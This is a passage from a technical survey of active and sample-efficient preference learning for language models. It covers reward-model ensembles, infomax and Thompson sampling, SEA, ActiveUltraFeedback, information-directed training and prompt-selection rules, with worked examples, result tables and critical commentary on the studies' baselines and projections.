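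The heads must not become too alike during training. One method penalises each head for moving away from its random initial weights. Another, randomised prior functions, which Asghari and colleagues use, makes each head's score the sum of the outputs of two networks, a random one that is never trained and one trained on the labels. For example, if the untrained networks of two heads give a familiar response +2 and −1, and the labels imply a score of 0.5, the trained networks learn corrections of −1.5 and +1.5, so both heads score it 0.5. The trained networks have learned no such corrections for an unfamiliar kind of response, so the untrained networks still make the heads' scores differ.

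All heads score responses using the shared network's embeddings. If two responses have the same embedding, each head gives both the same score, and the ensemble shows no disagreement even if people would strongly prefer one. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways to estimate reward uncertainty and found that the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. No method was best on every dataset and model size. Small heads on a frozen network did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model than when it was a general-purpose language model. However, the better starting models had learned from about 26 million preference pairs, so they are an odd choice for a method meant to save labels.

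*RewardUQ* also notes that comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the reward, so each head's scores can shift by a different constant. The heads may then give the same response very different scores while producing identical rankings. To prevent this, the framework adds a penalty that keeps scores centred on zero. Rules that use only the difference between two responses' scores avoid the problem, because each head's constant cancels.

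### Three heads and three responses

Take the three answers to the Shrek request again, and suppose that an ensemble of three heads scores them as follows.

| Head | "Ogre." | Plain "Yes" | Reply in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The Bradley-Terry formula turns each head's scores into a probability that one response beats another.

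| Comparison | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain "Yes" beats "Ogre." | 73% | 73% | 77% | 74% | 0.0003 |
| In character beats "Ogre." | 95% | 27% | 73% | 65% | 0.081 |
| In character beats plain "Yes" | 88% | 12% | 45% | 48% | 0.097 |

The last pair has the largest variance, so a rule based on disagreement selects it for the oracle to judge. Researchers call this rule infomax because it is meant to maximise the information in the verdict. Variance is a reasonable guide to that information, as we can see by treating the heads as three equally likely theories of what the judge wants. If the reply in character beats the plain "Yes", their probabilities become 61%, 8% and 31%, and if it loses, they become 8%, 57% and 35%. A win for the plain "Yes" over "Ogre." would leave all three close to a third.

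A mean near 50% would not be enough to identify the pair. Suppose that a fourth answer, "Sure, I can do that", gets the same score as the plain "Yes" from every head. Their predicted win rate is exactly 50%, but the variance is zero. For $K$ heads with predictions $p_k$ and mean $\bar p$, the uncertainty about a verdict divides into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) \;=\; \underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k (p_k-\bar p)^2}_{\text{disagreement between heads}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)}_{\text{noise in the verdict}}.$$

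Between the in-character reply and the plain "Yes", disagreement accounts for 0.097 of the 0.250 total and noise for the other 0.153. Between the two near-identical answers, noise accounts for the whole 0.250.

Taking the variance over win probabilities rather than score gaps also matters. Suppose the heads score one response 4, 6 and 8 points above another. The variance of the gap is about 2.7, the same as for the reply in character against the plain "Yes". But the predicted win rates are 98.2%, 99.8% and 99.97%, so the verdict is almost certain and would teach the reward model almost nothing.

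### Thompson sampling

A weakness of infomax is that it gives equal weight to all knowledge about rewards. For example, suppose the Shrek example also had two off-topic replies, which head 1 scores −3 and −6, head 2 scores −6 and −3, and head 3 scores −4.5 each. The variance for this pair is 0.137, higher than for any other pair, so infomax would use a label to find out which of two useless replies is worse.

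Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, concentrates on responses that might be the best. The learner draws a plausible reward function at random, in proportion to how well the evidence supports it, and picks the response which that function ranks first. With an ensemble, the learner chooses a head at random and takes its top-ranked response. Head 1 ranks the reply in character first, and the other two rank the plain "Yes" first, so the learner picks the reply in character a third of the time and the plain "Yes" two thirds of the time. It never picks "Ogre." or an off-topic reply. As labels accumulate and the heads converge, they rank the same response first, and exploration decreases automatically.

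Double Thompson sampling draws one head to choose the first response and another to choose the second, repeating the second draw until the responses differ. If repeated draws keep giving the same response, it picks the second at random. In the example, it always compares the in-character reply with the plain "Yes".

### Learning the reward model alone

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested these rules with a fixed language model, training only the reward model. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, generated 100 candidate responses for each prompt from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The reward model had ten heads on Gemini Nano's frozen embeddings. After every 32 comparisons, the researchers updated it using a store of the 3,200 most recent comparisons.

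The oracle was a larger reward model, built on Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human preference data. It picked winners at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the experiment includes the noise that deterministic oracles leave out. Given the same comparison twice, it picked the same winner 62% of the time on average, roughly the agreement rate that a 75–25 split between raters would produce.

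| Rule | What it uses | How it selects two of the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Nothing | Two different random samples |
| Boltzmann | One reward estimate | At random, favouring high scores |
| Infomax | Ensemble | The pair with the most variable predicted winner |
| Double Thompson sampling | Ensemble | The favourites of two randomly drawn heads |

To measure progress, the researchers had the learned reward model pick the best of 100 new candidates and compared that pick with a single ordinary response from Gemini Nano. The win rate was the oracle's preference probability for the pick, averaged over 2,048 prompts.

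Double Thompson sampling finished with the highest win rate. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match the win rate passive selection reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to it choosing pairs that provide information that doesn't help to find good responses. Increasing the ensemble beyond ten heads brought little gain.

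Double Thompson sampling's tenfold advantage comes partly from collecting comparisons between strong candidates, whereas passive selection mostly compares ordinary ones. This helps because the test measures how well a model picks the best of 100 candidates. Boltzmann selection also favours strong candidates, but it doesn't use an ensemble to estimate uncertainty. Double Thompson sampling clearly beat it at every temperature tried, so uncertainty estimates must account for part of the advantage.

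For one test prompt, for example, the oracle preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. With Boltzmann selection, the reward model still ranked the wrong response higher after 40,000 labels. The ensemble also ranked the wrong one higher at times, but its uncertainty range still included the right answer, and its ranking eventually became correct. A single estimate that wrongly ranks a response second does little to make the rule test that response again.

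The ensemble and the single reward model predicted individual verdicts about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting several related verdicts together, where the outcome of one comparison should change the forecast for the next. An ensemble can capture these links between verdicts because each head makes a consistent set of predictions. Ordinary accuracy, which scores each verdict separately, would not have revealed this difference.

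All the win rates levelled off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the reward model, which trains only small heads on a frozen network. The win rates are also limited because the language model that writes the responses is not updated.

### Updating the policy as well

SEA, short for sample-efficient alignment, removes that second limit. Liu and colleagues update the policy throughout training, so that the candidates improve along with the reward model. In the version for paid annotators, each round works as follows:

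1. The current policy writes 20 candidates for a prompt.
2. One of 20 heads, drawn at random, picks its favourite as the first response.
3. The second response is the candidate whose result against the first varies most between heads.
4. The oracle compares the two. All the heads train on the comparisons collected so far, and the policy trains on the new pair with a loss such as DPO.
5. After the first 1,000 samples, about 30% of the pairs skip the oracle. A randomly drawn head labels them, and they train only the policy.

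The third step is designed for best-arm identification, the bandit-theory term for finding the best option in as few trials as possible, even if the options tried along the way are poor. It combines the strengths of the two earlier rules. The first response is always one that some head ranks highest, so the method does not waste a label on two off-topic replies. In the Shrek example, every head predicts almost no chance that an off-topic reply would beat the plain "Yes", so the method picks the in-character reply as the second response. For a live product, where users see both responses, Liu and colleagues replace this step with a second Thompson draw.

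The labels in the fifth step come from the ensemble, so they contain no new information about the judge. Training on them aligns the policy with what the heads have already learned, including their disagreements. If the policy learned only from the oracle's verdicts, its candidates might no longer include the different responses that individual heads score highest, and Thompson sampling would have little to choose from.

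Liu and colleagues tested SEA on summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and a budget of 50,000 labels. Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, provided the preference labels and evaluated the results. With DPO, SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as passive online training to reach the same win rate. SEA also beat passive training with the IPO and SLiC losses at every model size, though by less than with DPO.

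The comparison included two other active methods. XPO, the exploration bonus described earlier, did slightly better than passive training with the smallest model and worse with the larger ones. Active preference learning (APL), which chooses pairs by their implicit rewards instead of using an ensemble, saved many labels at 1 billion parameters but almost none at 6.9 billion.

SEA benefits from its ensemble's labels as well as from its choice of pairs. When the ensemble labels 30% of the pairs, ten training pairs need only seven outside labels, which would save some labels even if the choice of pairs made no difference. Liu and colleagues therefore tested the components separately on the 1-billion-parameter model. Adding the ensemble and active selection improved on passive online DPO, and adding the ensemble's labels improved the policy again. The variants ranked in the same order when the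 reward model also picked the best of several responses at test time. A variant modelled on Dwaracherla and colleagues' design, which kept the policy fixed, stopped improving once its reward model had converged.

Liu and colleagues also compared three selection rules. Double Thompson sampling produced the best responses during training, which matters to users of a live product, and a pure uncertainty rule produced the worst. But on new prompts, the trained policy improved fastest with SEA's rule for annotators, followed by pure uncertainty and then double Thompson sampling. Two responses of similarly high quality give DPO a weak signal, as Wang and colleagues found in self-rewarding training. The pure uncertainty rule in this test used the variance of score gaps, so it may have used some labels on comparisons with an obvious winner.

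Because Skywork-Reward is deterministic, Liu and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini as a less predictable judge. The results fluctuated more, and the two rival methods swapped ranks. APL improved quickly at first but ended below passive training, while XPO ended above it. SEA was still the most efficient, which suggests that its advantage does not depend on a deterministic oracle. All of these tests used one summarisation task and models that were small and dated even in 2024.

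### When informative pairs are poor training material

SEA uses each pair the oracle labels both to train the reward model on the judge's preferences and to train the policy through DPO. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) shows that a pair that is good for training the reward model can be bad for training the policy.

The researchers collected answers to the UltraFeedback prompts from 30 open models in 12 families. An ensemble of small heads estimated each answer's quality and how uncertain that estimate was. A selection rule picked two answers per prompt, and a language model judged them. The researchers trained the ensemble on these judgments before the next batch. For each selection rule, they used the finished dataset to train the supervised version of Tulu 3 8B with DPO and, separately, to train a new reward model. The table gives gains in percentage points.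 The policy average covers school mathematics, precise instructions, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2.0, and RewardBench 2 tests reward models.

| Selection rule | Answers judged per prompt | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Policy average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | +7.7 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Infomax | 2 | +2.0 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +3.7 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 2 | +25.9 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
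| DeltaUCB | 2 | +28.1 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Best against worst | 30 | +28.9 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Large Qwen against small Qwen | 0 | +31.6 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

For the policy, infomax and double Thompson sampling did worse than choosing pairs at random. For the reward model, infomax did better than random by 1.9 points, just under the study's two-point threshold for significance. Double Thompson sampling found good answers, but it often compared two strong ones, which left DPO with little contrast to learn from.

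The researchers designed two rules to select pairs with a large gap in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling draws one head and takes the response it ranks first, then draws another head and takes the response it ranks last. DeltaUCB gives one response its highest plausible score and the other its lowest, then picks the pair with the greatest chance of a clear win. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by these rules outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random pairs.

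The delta-learning recipe from Olmo 3, in the last row of the table, gave the best policy and the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the weak reward model to a lack of variety, since the same two models write every pair. Much of the recipe's lead for the policy came from AlpacaEval, and the lead shrank considerably when IPO or SimPO replaced DPO as the loss. Random selection and double Thompson sampling did far better with those two losses than with DPO, though only on large datasets, so the poor results of the exploration rules are partly due to DPO.

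Liu and colleagues' uncertainty-based rule, by contrast, helped DPO. Their method, SEA, selects among responses generated by the model in training, while Melikidze and colleagues select once from a pool of responses generated by other models. The strongest and weakest models in that pool differ enormously in quality, so a rule that ignores the gap performs much worse than one that uses it. Neither study tested the other's rule in its own setting.

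### One pair for the oracle, others for the policy

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari and colleagues) avoids the conflict by training the reward model and the policy on different pairs. The reward model learns from the most uncertain pair, which the oracle labels. The policy then learns mostly from pairs with a large estimated gap in reward, which need no labels because the reward model compares them.

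The policy was a supervised fine-tuned version of Gemma 9B, an open Google model. The researchers drew 202,000 prompts from an internal collection covering writing, coding, mathematics, science and other subjects. They used 200,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. The simulated rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Like the oracle in Dwaracherla and colleagues' study, it picked each winner at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. Labels arrived in batches of 64, with one comparison per prompt.

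| Algorithm | Writer of the responses | Pair sent to the rater | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Two random samples | Reward model on all the labels, then the policy |
| Periodic | The latest policy, replaced every 400 batches | Two random samples | Both models retrained from the start at each replacement |
| Online | The current policy | Two of 16 samples, at random | Both models adjusted after every batch |
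| Information-directed | The current policy | The two of 16 with the largest variance | As for online, plus the ensemble |

For the last algorithm, the reward model has one main head and an ensemble of 100 others. For each of the 120 possible pairs, the 100 heads predict which response the rater would choose, and the pair with the highest variance becomes the query:

$$(y_*, y'_*) = \arg\max_{y,y'} \operatorname{Var}_k\big[p_k(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

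For example, one prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from vegetables is positive or negative. Before any labels had arrived, the pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which are different answers, so a label would show which one is preferred.

This is infomax, the rule that did worse than double Thompson sampling in the 2024 experiment by some of the same researchers. The new study does not compare the two rules. Infomax plausibly does better here because the policy now improves during training. Infomax wastes labels on poor responses, and an improving policy produces fewer of them. Taking 16 candidates instead of 100 also leaves fewer strange ones for it to choose.

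### Keeping online training stable

The policy update does not use DPO. For a response $y$ paired with $y'$, it changes the log-probability of $y$ in proportion to

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 + \epsilon,$$

where $p$ is the reward model's prediction and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant, the "affirmative nudge". A separate penalty holds the policy near a moving average of its own recent weights. Each pair enters the update in both orders. If the reward model gives $y$ an 80% chance of winning, the two signals without the nudge are +0.3 and −0.3. With an illustrative nudge of 0.05, they become +0.35 and −0.25, so the winner gains a little more than the loser loses.

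Without this small change, the win rate of online training rose for a time and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate prevented the collapse, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

Asghari and colleagues do not explain why the nudge works. Adding a constant to every signal would have no effect on average if the responses were ordinary samples from the policy, for the same reason that SELM's term vanishes at the start of a round. But in this experiment the policy samples each token from only the five most probable. Slightly reinforcing every response therefore moves probability towards tokens that the policy can sample and away from the thousands of others. That could counter the shift of probability towards unseen responses, which Tang and colleagues observed.

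Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the rater's choices, without a reward model. Their best version improved on offline training but was not competitive with the online algorithm. This result challenges SELM, XPO and the other methods that add a bonus to DPO, which also train without a separate reward model. It is not a direct test of them, because the researchers do not name the methods they tried.

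A reward model lets the policy learn from comparisons that nobody labelled. In each round, the policy trains on the 64 labelled pairs and on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to the same prompts. It then generates 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts and trains on two pairs from each prompt, again matching high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones. Each round therefore provides 256 training pairs from 64 labels. SEA's internal labels also let the policy learn from unlabelled comparisons, on a smaller scale, and they too improved it.

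### How much came from choosing the pairs

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed algorithm matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Several changes contributed to this reduction. Moving from offline to online training adds fresh responses, continual updates, the nudge, and training on the best and worst of 16 candidates. Moving from online to information-directed training changes how the pair is chosen and adds the ensemble needed to choose it. The extra layers in the reward model's head probably do not explain the gain from online to information-directed training, because the researchers found that these layers did not help the other algorithms.

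Both steps improved the win rate, and Asghari and colleagues call each gain enormous. But they show the separate gains only as curves and give no label count for either step, so the tenfold figure does not measure how much choosing the pair adds.

The three studies measure their savings against different baselines. Dwaracherla and colleagues' factor of ten for active selection is relative to passive selection when only the reward model learns. Liu and colleagues' factor of two to five for SEA is relative to passive training that is already online. Asghari and colleagues' factor of ten is relative to offline training. Liu and colleagues' comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of active elicitation, but the internal labels also contribute to the savings.

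The simulated rater in the Gemma experiment also judged the responses used to calculate the final win rates, so these rates measure how quickly the method learns this rater's preferences, including any that people do not share.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that with a million labels, their algorithm would match offline training on a billion. This thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve of the form

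$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the win rate $w$ after $n$ labels, separately for each algorithm. The curve passes through 50%, a tie with the starting model, at $n = a$. After that, each doubling of the labels multiplies the remaining distance from a 100% win rate by $2^{-b}$.

The fitted values of $a$ and $b$ are unpublished, but the ratio of the exponents can be estimated from the two stated gains. Setting the curves equal shows that the number of offline labels needed to match $n$ efficient ones grows as $n^{b_{\text{efficient}}/b_{\text{offline}}}$. When the number of efficient labels grows by a factor of 50, from 20,000 to a million, the matching number of offline labels grows by a factor of 5,000, from 200,000 to a billion, so the ratio must be about 2.2.

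| Ratio of exponents | Projected gain at a million labels, starting from tenfold at 20,000 |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | About 1,000 |
| 2.0 | 500 |
| 1.5 | 71 |
| 1.0 | 10 |

The projection is thus sensitive to small errors in the fit, and it extrapolates far beyond the data. The training set had 200,000 prompts with one comparison each, so a million labels is at least five times as many as any run used, and a billion is at least 5,000 times as many. The formula also assumes that both algorithms approach a 100% win rate if training continues long enough. The curves in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments flattened once the reward model reached its capacity, and a nine-billion-parameter policy must have a limit too. If the efficient algorithm reaches its limit first, the gain will stop growing.

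Other groups will also find the measured result hard to check. Asghari and colleagues write that they do not intend to give enough detail to reproduce it. They omit the size of the nudge and the weight of the penalty, and the prompts come from an internal collection.

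## Choosing which prompts are worth a label

Asghari and colleagues' algorithm looks for the most informative pair of responses to each prompt, but it still uses a label on every prompt, and some prompts aren't worth labeling. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Are you an AI assistant?", to which a model's sampled answers are all minor variations on yes. The policy learns very little from the oracle's comparison of any two of them. A method that skips such prompts can use its labels on others.

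### Selecting from a pool

Most methods for choosing prompts use pool-based active learning, in which a learner has a large pool of unlabelled examples and repeatedly picks a few for the oracle to label. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, adapted it to DPO. This is the APL method that Liu and colleagues later compared with SEA. On the task of summarising Reddit posts, it works as follows:

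1. Draw 2,048 prompts at random from the pool.
2. Have the current policy write two responses to each.
3. Score every pair with an acquisition rule.
4. Send the 128 highest-scoring pairs to the oracle.
5. Train the original model afresh on all the verdicts so far, and return to step 1.

The policy generates 16 pairs for each one that the oracle judges, so the method saves labels by using more computation. A photo classifier can score existing unlabelled photos, but here the policy must generate the pairs before the rule can score them.

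The main alternative to ranking the whole pool is selective sampling, where examples arrive in a stream and the learner decides whether to request a label for each one as it comes. It compares each example's score with a threshold, so the total number of labels isn't known in advance.

### Looking for confident mistakes

Muldrew and colleagues tried two signals. One is the entropy of the policy's answers to a prompt, which they estimate from $N = 8$ samples:

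$$H(x) \approx -\frac1N \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x).$$

A prompt gets a high entropy score if the policy spreads its probability over many different answers. The score is calculated from the log-probability of the whole answer, which falls with every extra token, so prompts that call for long answers also tend to score higher. It doesn't account for the oracle's preferences, so a request for a poem scores highly whether or not readers would prefer one of the poems to another.

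The other signal is the margin between the two implicit rewards,

$$\big|\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big|,$$

and the rule selects the pairs with the largest margins. These are the pairs whose order the policy is surest about, which looks like the wrong place to spend labels. But the policy is sometimes sure and wrong, and DPO gives such a pair almost its full weight in the update. When the researchers examined the selected pairs, they found many confident mistakes among them.

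At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and the margin rule cannot rank the prompts. As a result, the first 128 labels were about equally useful under every rule.

The experiments used two models of about 800 million parameters. GPT-2 completed film reviews with positive sentiment (IMDB), and Pythia summarised Reddit posts (TL;DR). GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. The researchers chose it over GPT-3.5 because its judgements were more consistent. When asked twice about the same 50 pairs, GPT-4 gave the same answer more than 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 only about 60%. The win rates below are averaged over nine runs and measured against the starting model on IMDB and human summaries on TL;DR.

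| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Margin | Entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| IMDB | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| IMDB | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| TL;DR | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| TL;DR | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| TL;DR | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

On IMDB, the combined rule did about as well with 512 labels as random selection with 768, a saving of a third. On TL;DR, the margin rule did better with 384 labels than random selection with 512. The standard errors are mostly around one point, so these savings are rough estimates. Entropy alone added little. The benefit may shrink with larger models, since Liu and colleagues found that this method saved almost no labels with a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

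### Asking only when unsure

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, use the same margin in the opposite way. Their method, ADPO, is a form of selective sampling. It queries the oracle when the margin is below a threshold $\Gamma$, and otherwise trains on the policy's own prediction:

$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} \text{the oracle's verdict} & \text{if } |\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)| < \Gamma,\\ \text{the response with the higher } \hat r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

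The paper prints the inequalities the other way round, but its explanation and its results fit only this version. With $\Gamma = 1.5$, the policy labels a pair itself once it gives one response at least an 82% chance of winning. ADPO queries every pair at first because all the margins are zero. As the margins grow, the policy labels more pairs itself.

Ji and colleagues trained the supervised checkpoint of Zephyr-7B on about 62,000 stored pairs and tested it on six academic benchmarks from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard.

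| Training | Labels | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.4 | 27.9 | 57.3 |
| DPO, intermediate checkpoint | 35,700 | 41.4 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 41.9 | 29.7 | 58.7 |
| ADPO, $\Gamma = 1.5$ | 32,000 | 45.5 | 28.5 | 59.0 |
| ADPO, $\Gamma = 1.0$ | 16,000 | 48.4 | 20.4 | 58.1 |
| ADPO without self-labelling, $\Gamma = 1.2$ | 43,000 | 41.8 | 28.8 | 58.5 |

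ADPO reportedly beats DPO with about half the labels. But ordinary DPO had nearly reached its final score after 35,700 labels, so the remaining labels improved its score very little on these tests, and stopping early would have saved them too. ADPO's lead also depends on one benchmark, TruthfulQA. On the other five, it averages about 0.3 points less than DPO trained on all the labels.

Most of the difference seems to come from the self-labelling. A lower threshold makes the policy label more pairs itself, which raises its TruthfulQA score but sharply lowers its score on GSM8K's mathematics problems. Without self-labelling, ADPO does slightly worse than DPO. None of the six benchmarks tests open-ended instruction following, so the experiment doesn't establish whether small margins are a good guide to which prompts are worth labelling there.

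Ji and colleagues also prove a result for a related algorithm. Suppose the reward is a linear function of $d$ known features and, for every prompt, the best response has a reward at least $\Delta$ higher than any worse response. Then the number of queries is of order $d^2/\Delta^2$, however long training lasts. This algorithm measures uncertainty by how well earlier comparisons cover a pair rather than by the pair's margin, and they acknowledge that the proof does not apply to ADPO.

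### What each margin is good for

A short calculation shows how both rules can be right. It follows from the DPO loss, though neither paper includes it. Let $p$ be the policy's forecast that the first response will win, and $q$ the true probability that the oracle picks it. If the first response wins, DPO raises its log-probability relative to the second's with weight $1-p$. If it loses, DPO lowers it with weight $p$. Leaving out the constant $\beta$, the average push is

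$$q(1-p) - (1-q)p = q - p.$$

So a label corrects the policy, on average, by as much as its forecast was wrong.

Early in training, forecasts are little better than guesses. If the policy gives a response a 90% chance of being picked but the oracle would pick it only half the time, the average push is −0.40, compared with −0.05 for a forecast of 55%. Prompts with large margins are the better choice at this stage because labeling them corrects misplaced confidence.

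Later in training, responses forecast to win 90% of the time may really win about that often, so the average push on them is about zero. The remaining errors are then among pairs that the policy cannot yet separate. If it gives a response a 55% chance of winning and the true figure is 90%, the average push is +0.35. Pairs with small margins are therefore the better choice at this stage, but two equally good responses also produce a small margin. The push on such a pair averages zero, and any single verdict is noise.

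*ActiveDPO* provides some evidence for this change over time. It tested Muldrew and colleagues' large-margin rule on Llama-2-7B, where the rule began well but did worse than random selection in later rounds. The paper gives the same explanation, that once the policy has learned from enough labels, the widest margins mostly belong to pairs it already orders correctly. On Gemma-2B, however, the rule performed well. How soon the change comes may depend on how accurate the policy's predictions are, and Tang and colleagues found that even their well-trained online policies ranked their own samples no better than chance.

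### Spread across candidate answers

The preference variance in the title of Guo and colleagues' paper takes its margins from a separate reward model, $r_\phi$. The policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the reward model forecasts the winner of every possible pair. Preference variance is the average squared distance of these forecasts from an even chance:

$$\text{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_i) - r_\phi(x,y_j)\big) - \tfrac12\Big)^2.$$

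It is zero when all the responses score the same and approaches 0.25 when every pair has an obvious winner. The three Shrek answers, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, give 0.134. Three answers with rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.001.

PVar is computed from a single reward model, unlike the variance in the infomax rule. It measures how clearly that model separates many pairs, so it does not show what the model still has to learn.

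Guo and colleagues prove that a prompt's DPO gradient is no larger than a constant times $\text{PVar}^{1/3}$ when PVar is computed from the policy's own forecasts. A prompt with very low PVar therefore cannot change the policy much, though a high PVar does not guarantee a large change. The bound is also loose, because the cube root means that a thousandfold drop in PVar lowers it only tenfold. A second theorem covers PVar computed from a separate reward model and adds error terms for the reward model's mistakes, its disagreement with the policy, and the policy's drift from its starting point.

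The average push gives a more direct reason to expect the rule to work. At the start of training, the policy's forecast is 50% for every pair, so the push is $q - \tfrac12$. If the reward model's forecasts match the oracle's, PVar equals the mean square of that push.

To test the rule, the researchers trained models on the half of the prompts with the highest PVar, a random half, or the half with the lowest. For each prompt, they used the reward model's highest-scoring response as the winner and its lowest-scoring response as the loser. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

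| Model | Prompts | Highest PVar | Random | Lowest PVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The high-PVar half ranked first every time, beating the random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points. PVar also beat a simpler rule, which picks the prompts with the largest gap between any two responses, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. That comparison used reward models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on two other datasets.

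The largest reported saving comes from UltraFeedback's stored pairs. Llama trained on the 10% of prompts with the highest PVar reached 34.3 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 30.3 on Arena-Hard, against 32.5 and 28.8 with the full dataset. Guo and colleagues describe these labels as human, although GPT-4 produced them. More importantly, they do not report a run on a random 10%, so perhaps any tenth of this dataset would have been enough.

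The saving also doesn't count the large set of preference labels already used to train the reward model. A developer who trusts a reward model enough to choose prompts with it could also use it to label the pairs, as the researchers did in their first experiment.

### Gradients and optimal design

All the rules so far score each prompt separately. If a pool contains forty similar requests for a cover letter, they will get similar scores and may fill a batch together. *ActiveDPO* avoids this by measuring how much a pair differs from those already chosen. For each pair it computes the vector

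$$g = \nabla_\theta \hat r(x,y_1) - \nabla_\theta \hat r(x,y_2),$$

which records how a small change in each of the policy's parameters would alter the margin. It then selects the pair with the largest

$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}, \qquad V = \sum_s g_s g_s^\top,$$

where the sum covers the pairs chosen earlier. DEPO's measure of uncertainty has the same form, but it uses a frozen model's hidden states. Here two pairs count as similar if they would train this particular policy in similar ways. The method updates $V$ after every choice, so once it has picked one cover letter, the others lose much of their score even within the same batch.

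The formula comes from a proof that the error in an estimated reward difference is at most a constant times this score, plus a small extra term. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a very wide, fully connected network. The researchers argue, less rigorously, that the conclusion extends to transformer language models.

Gradients with billions of entries are too large to store for every pair, so the method computes them only for LoRA weights, a small set of added parameters. It compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection and scales it to length one, so that answer length doesn't drive the choice of pairs. The paper is inconsistent about which bias this scaling removes. Longer answers are described as having smaller gradients in one passage and larger gradients in another. The scaling helped on WebGPT, a set of long-form questions, and made little difference on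 TL;DR.

In each round, the policy generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the rule chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. With Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, the rule generally led to higher average rewards than random selection, the large-margin rule and an optimal-design rule. The researchers do not say how many labels this advantage would save. They report that in one comparison the methods were performing equally well by the last round.

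Optimal experimental design is the older statistical theory behind such formulas. Its usual form assumes that the reward is a linear function of fixed features. If $z$ is the difference between two responses' features, the margin is $z^\top\theta$ for some unknown $\theta$, and the labels so far provide the information matrix

$$H = \sum_s \sigma'(z_s^\top\hat\theta)\, z_s z_s^\top,$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid. D-optimal design picks the pair that increases the determinant of $H$ the most, which shrinks the region where $\theta$ could lie. G-optimal design aims to reduce the largest uncertainty about any pair's margin, so it picks the pair with the largest $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$.

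*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* objects that both criteria consider how wide a confidence interval is and ignore where it lies. Suppose that one pair's margin is 3, give or take 2, and another's is 0.2, give or take 0.8. The first interval runs from 1 to 5, so the winner is already clear. The second runs from −0.6 to 1.0, so either response could be better. G-optimal design would still ask about the first pair. The paper's greedy rule instead picks the pair with the most "remaining uncertainty",

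$$\text{RU}(z) = D(z) - |z^\top\hat\theta|,$$

where $D(z)$ is half the width of the interval. This is −1 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second. The rule thus combines the optimal-design signal with a preference for small margins.

The greedy rule can save many labels when only a few pairs are hard. In the paper's example, $d$ unrelated pairs all have a margin of 1 except one, which has a small margin $\varepsilon$. G-optimal design needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels to settle every pair, while the greedy rule needs on the order of $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

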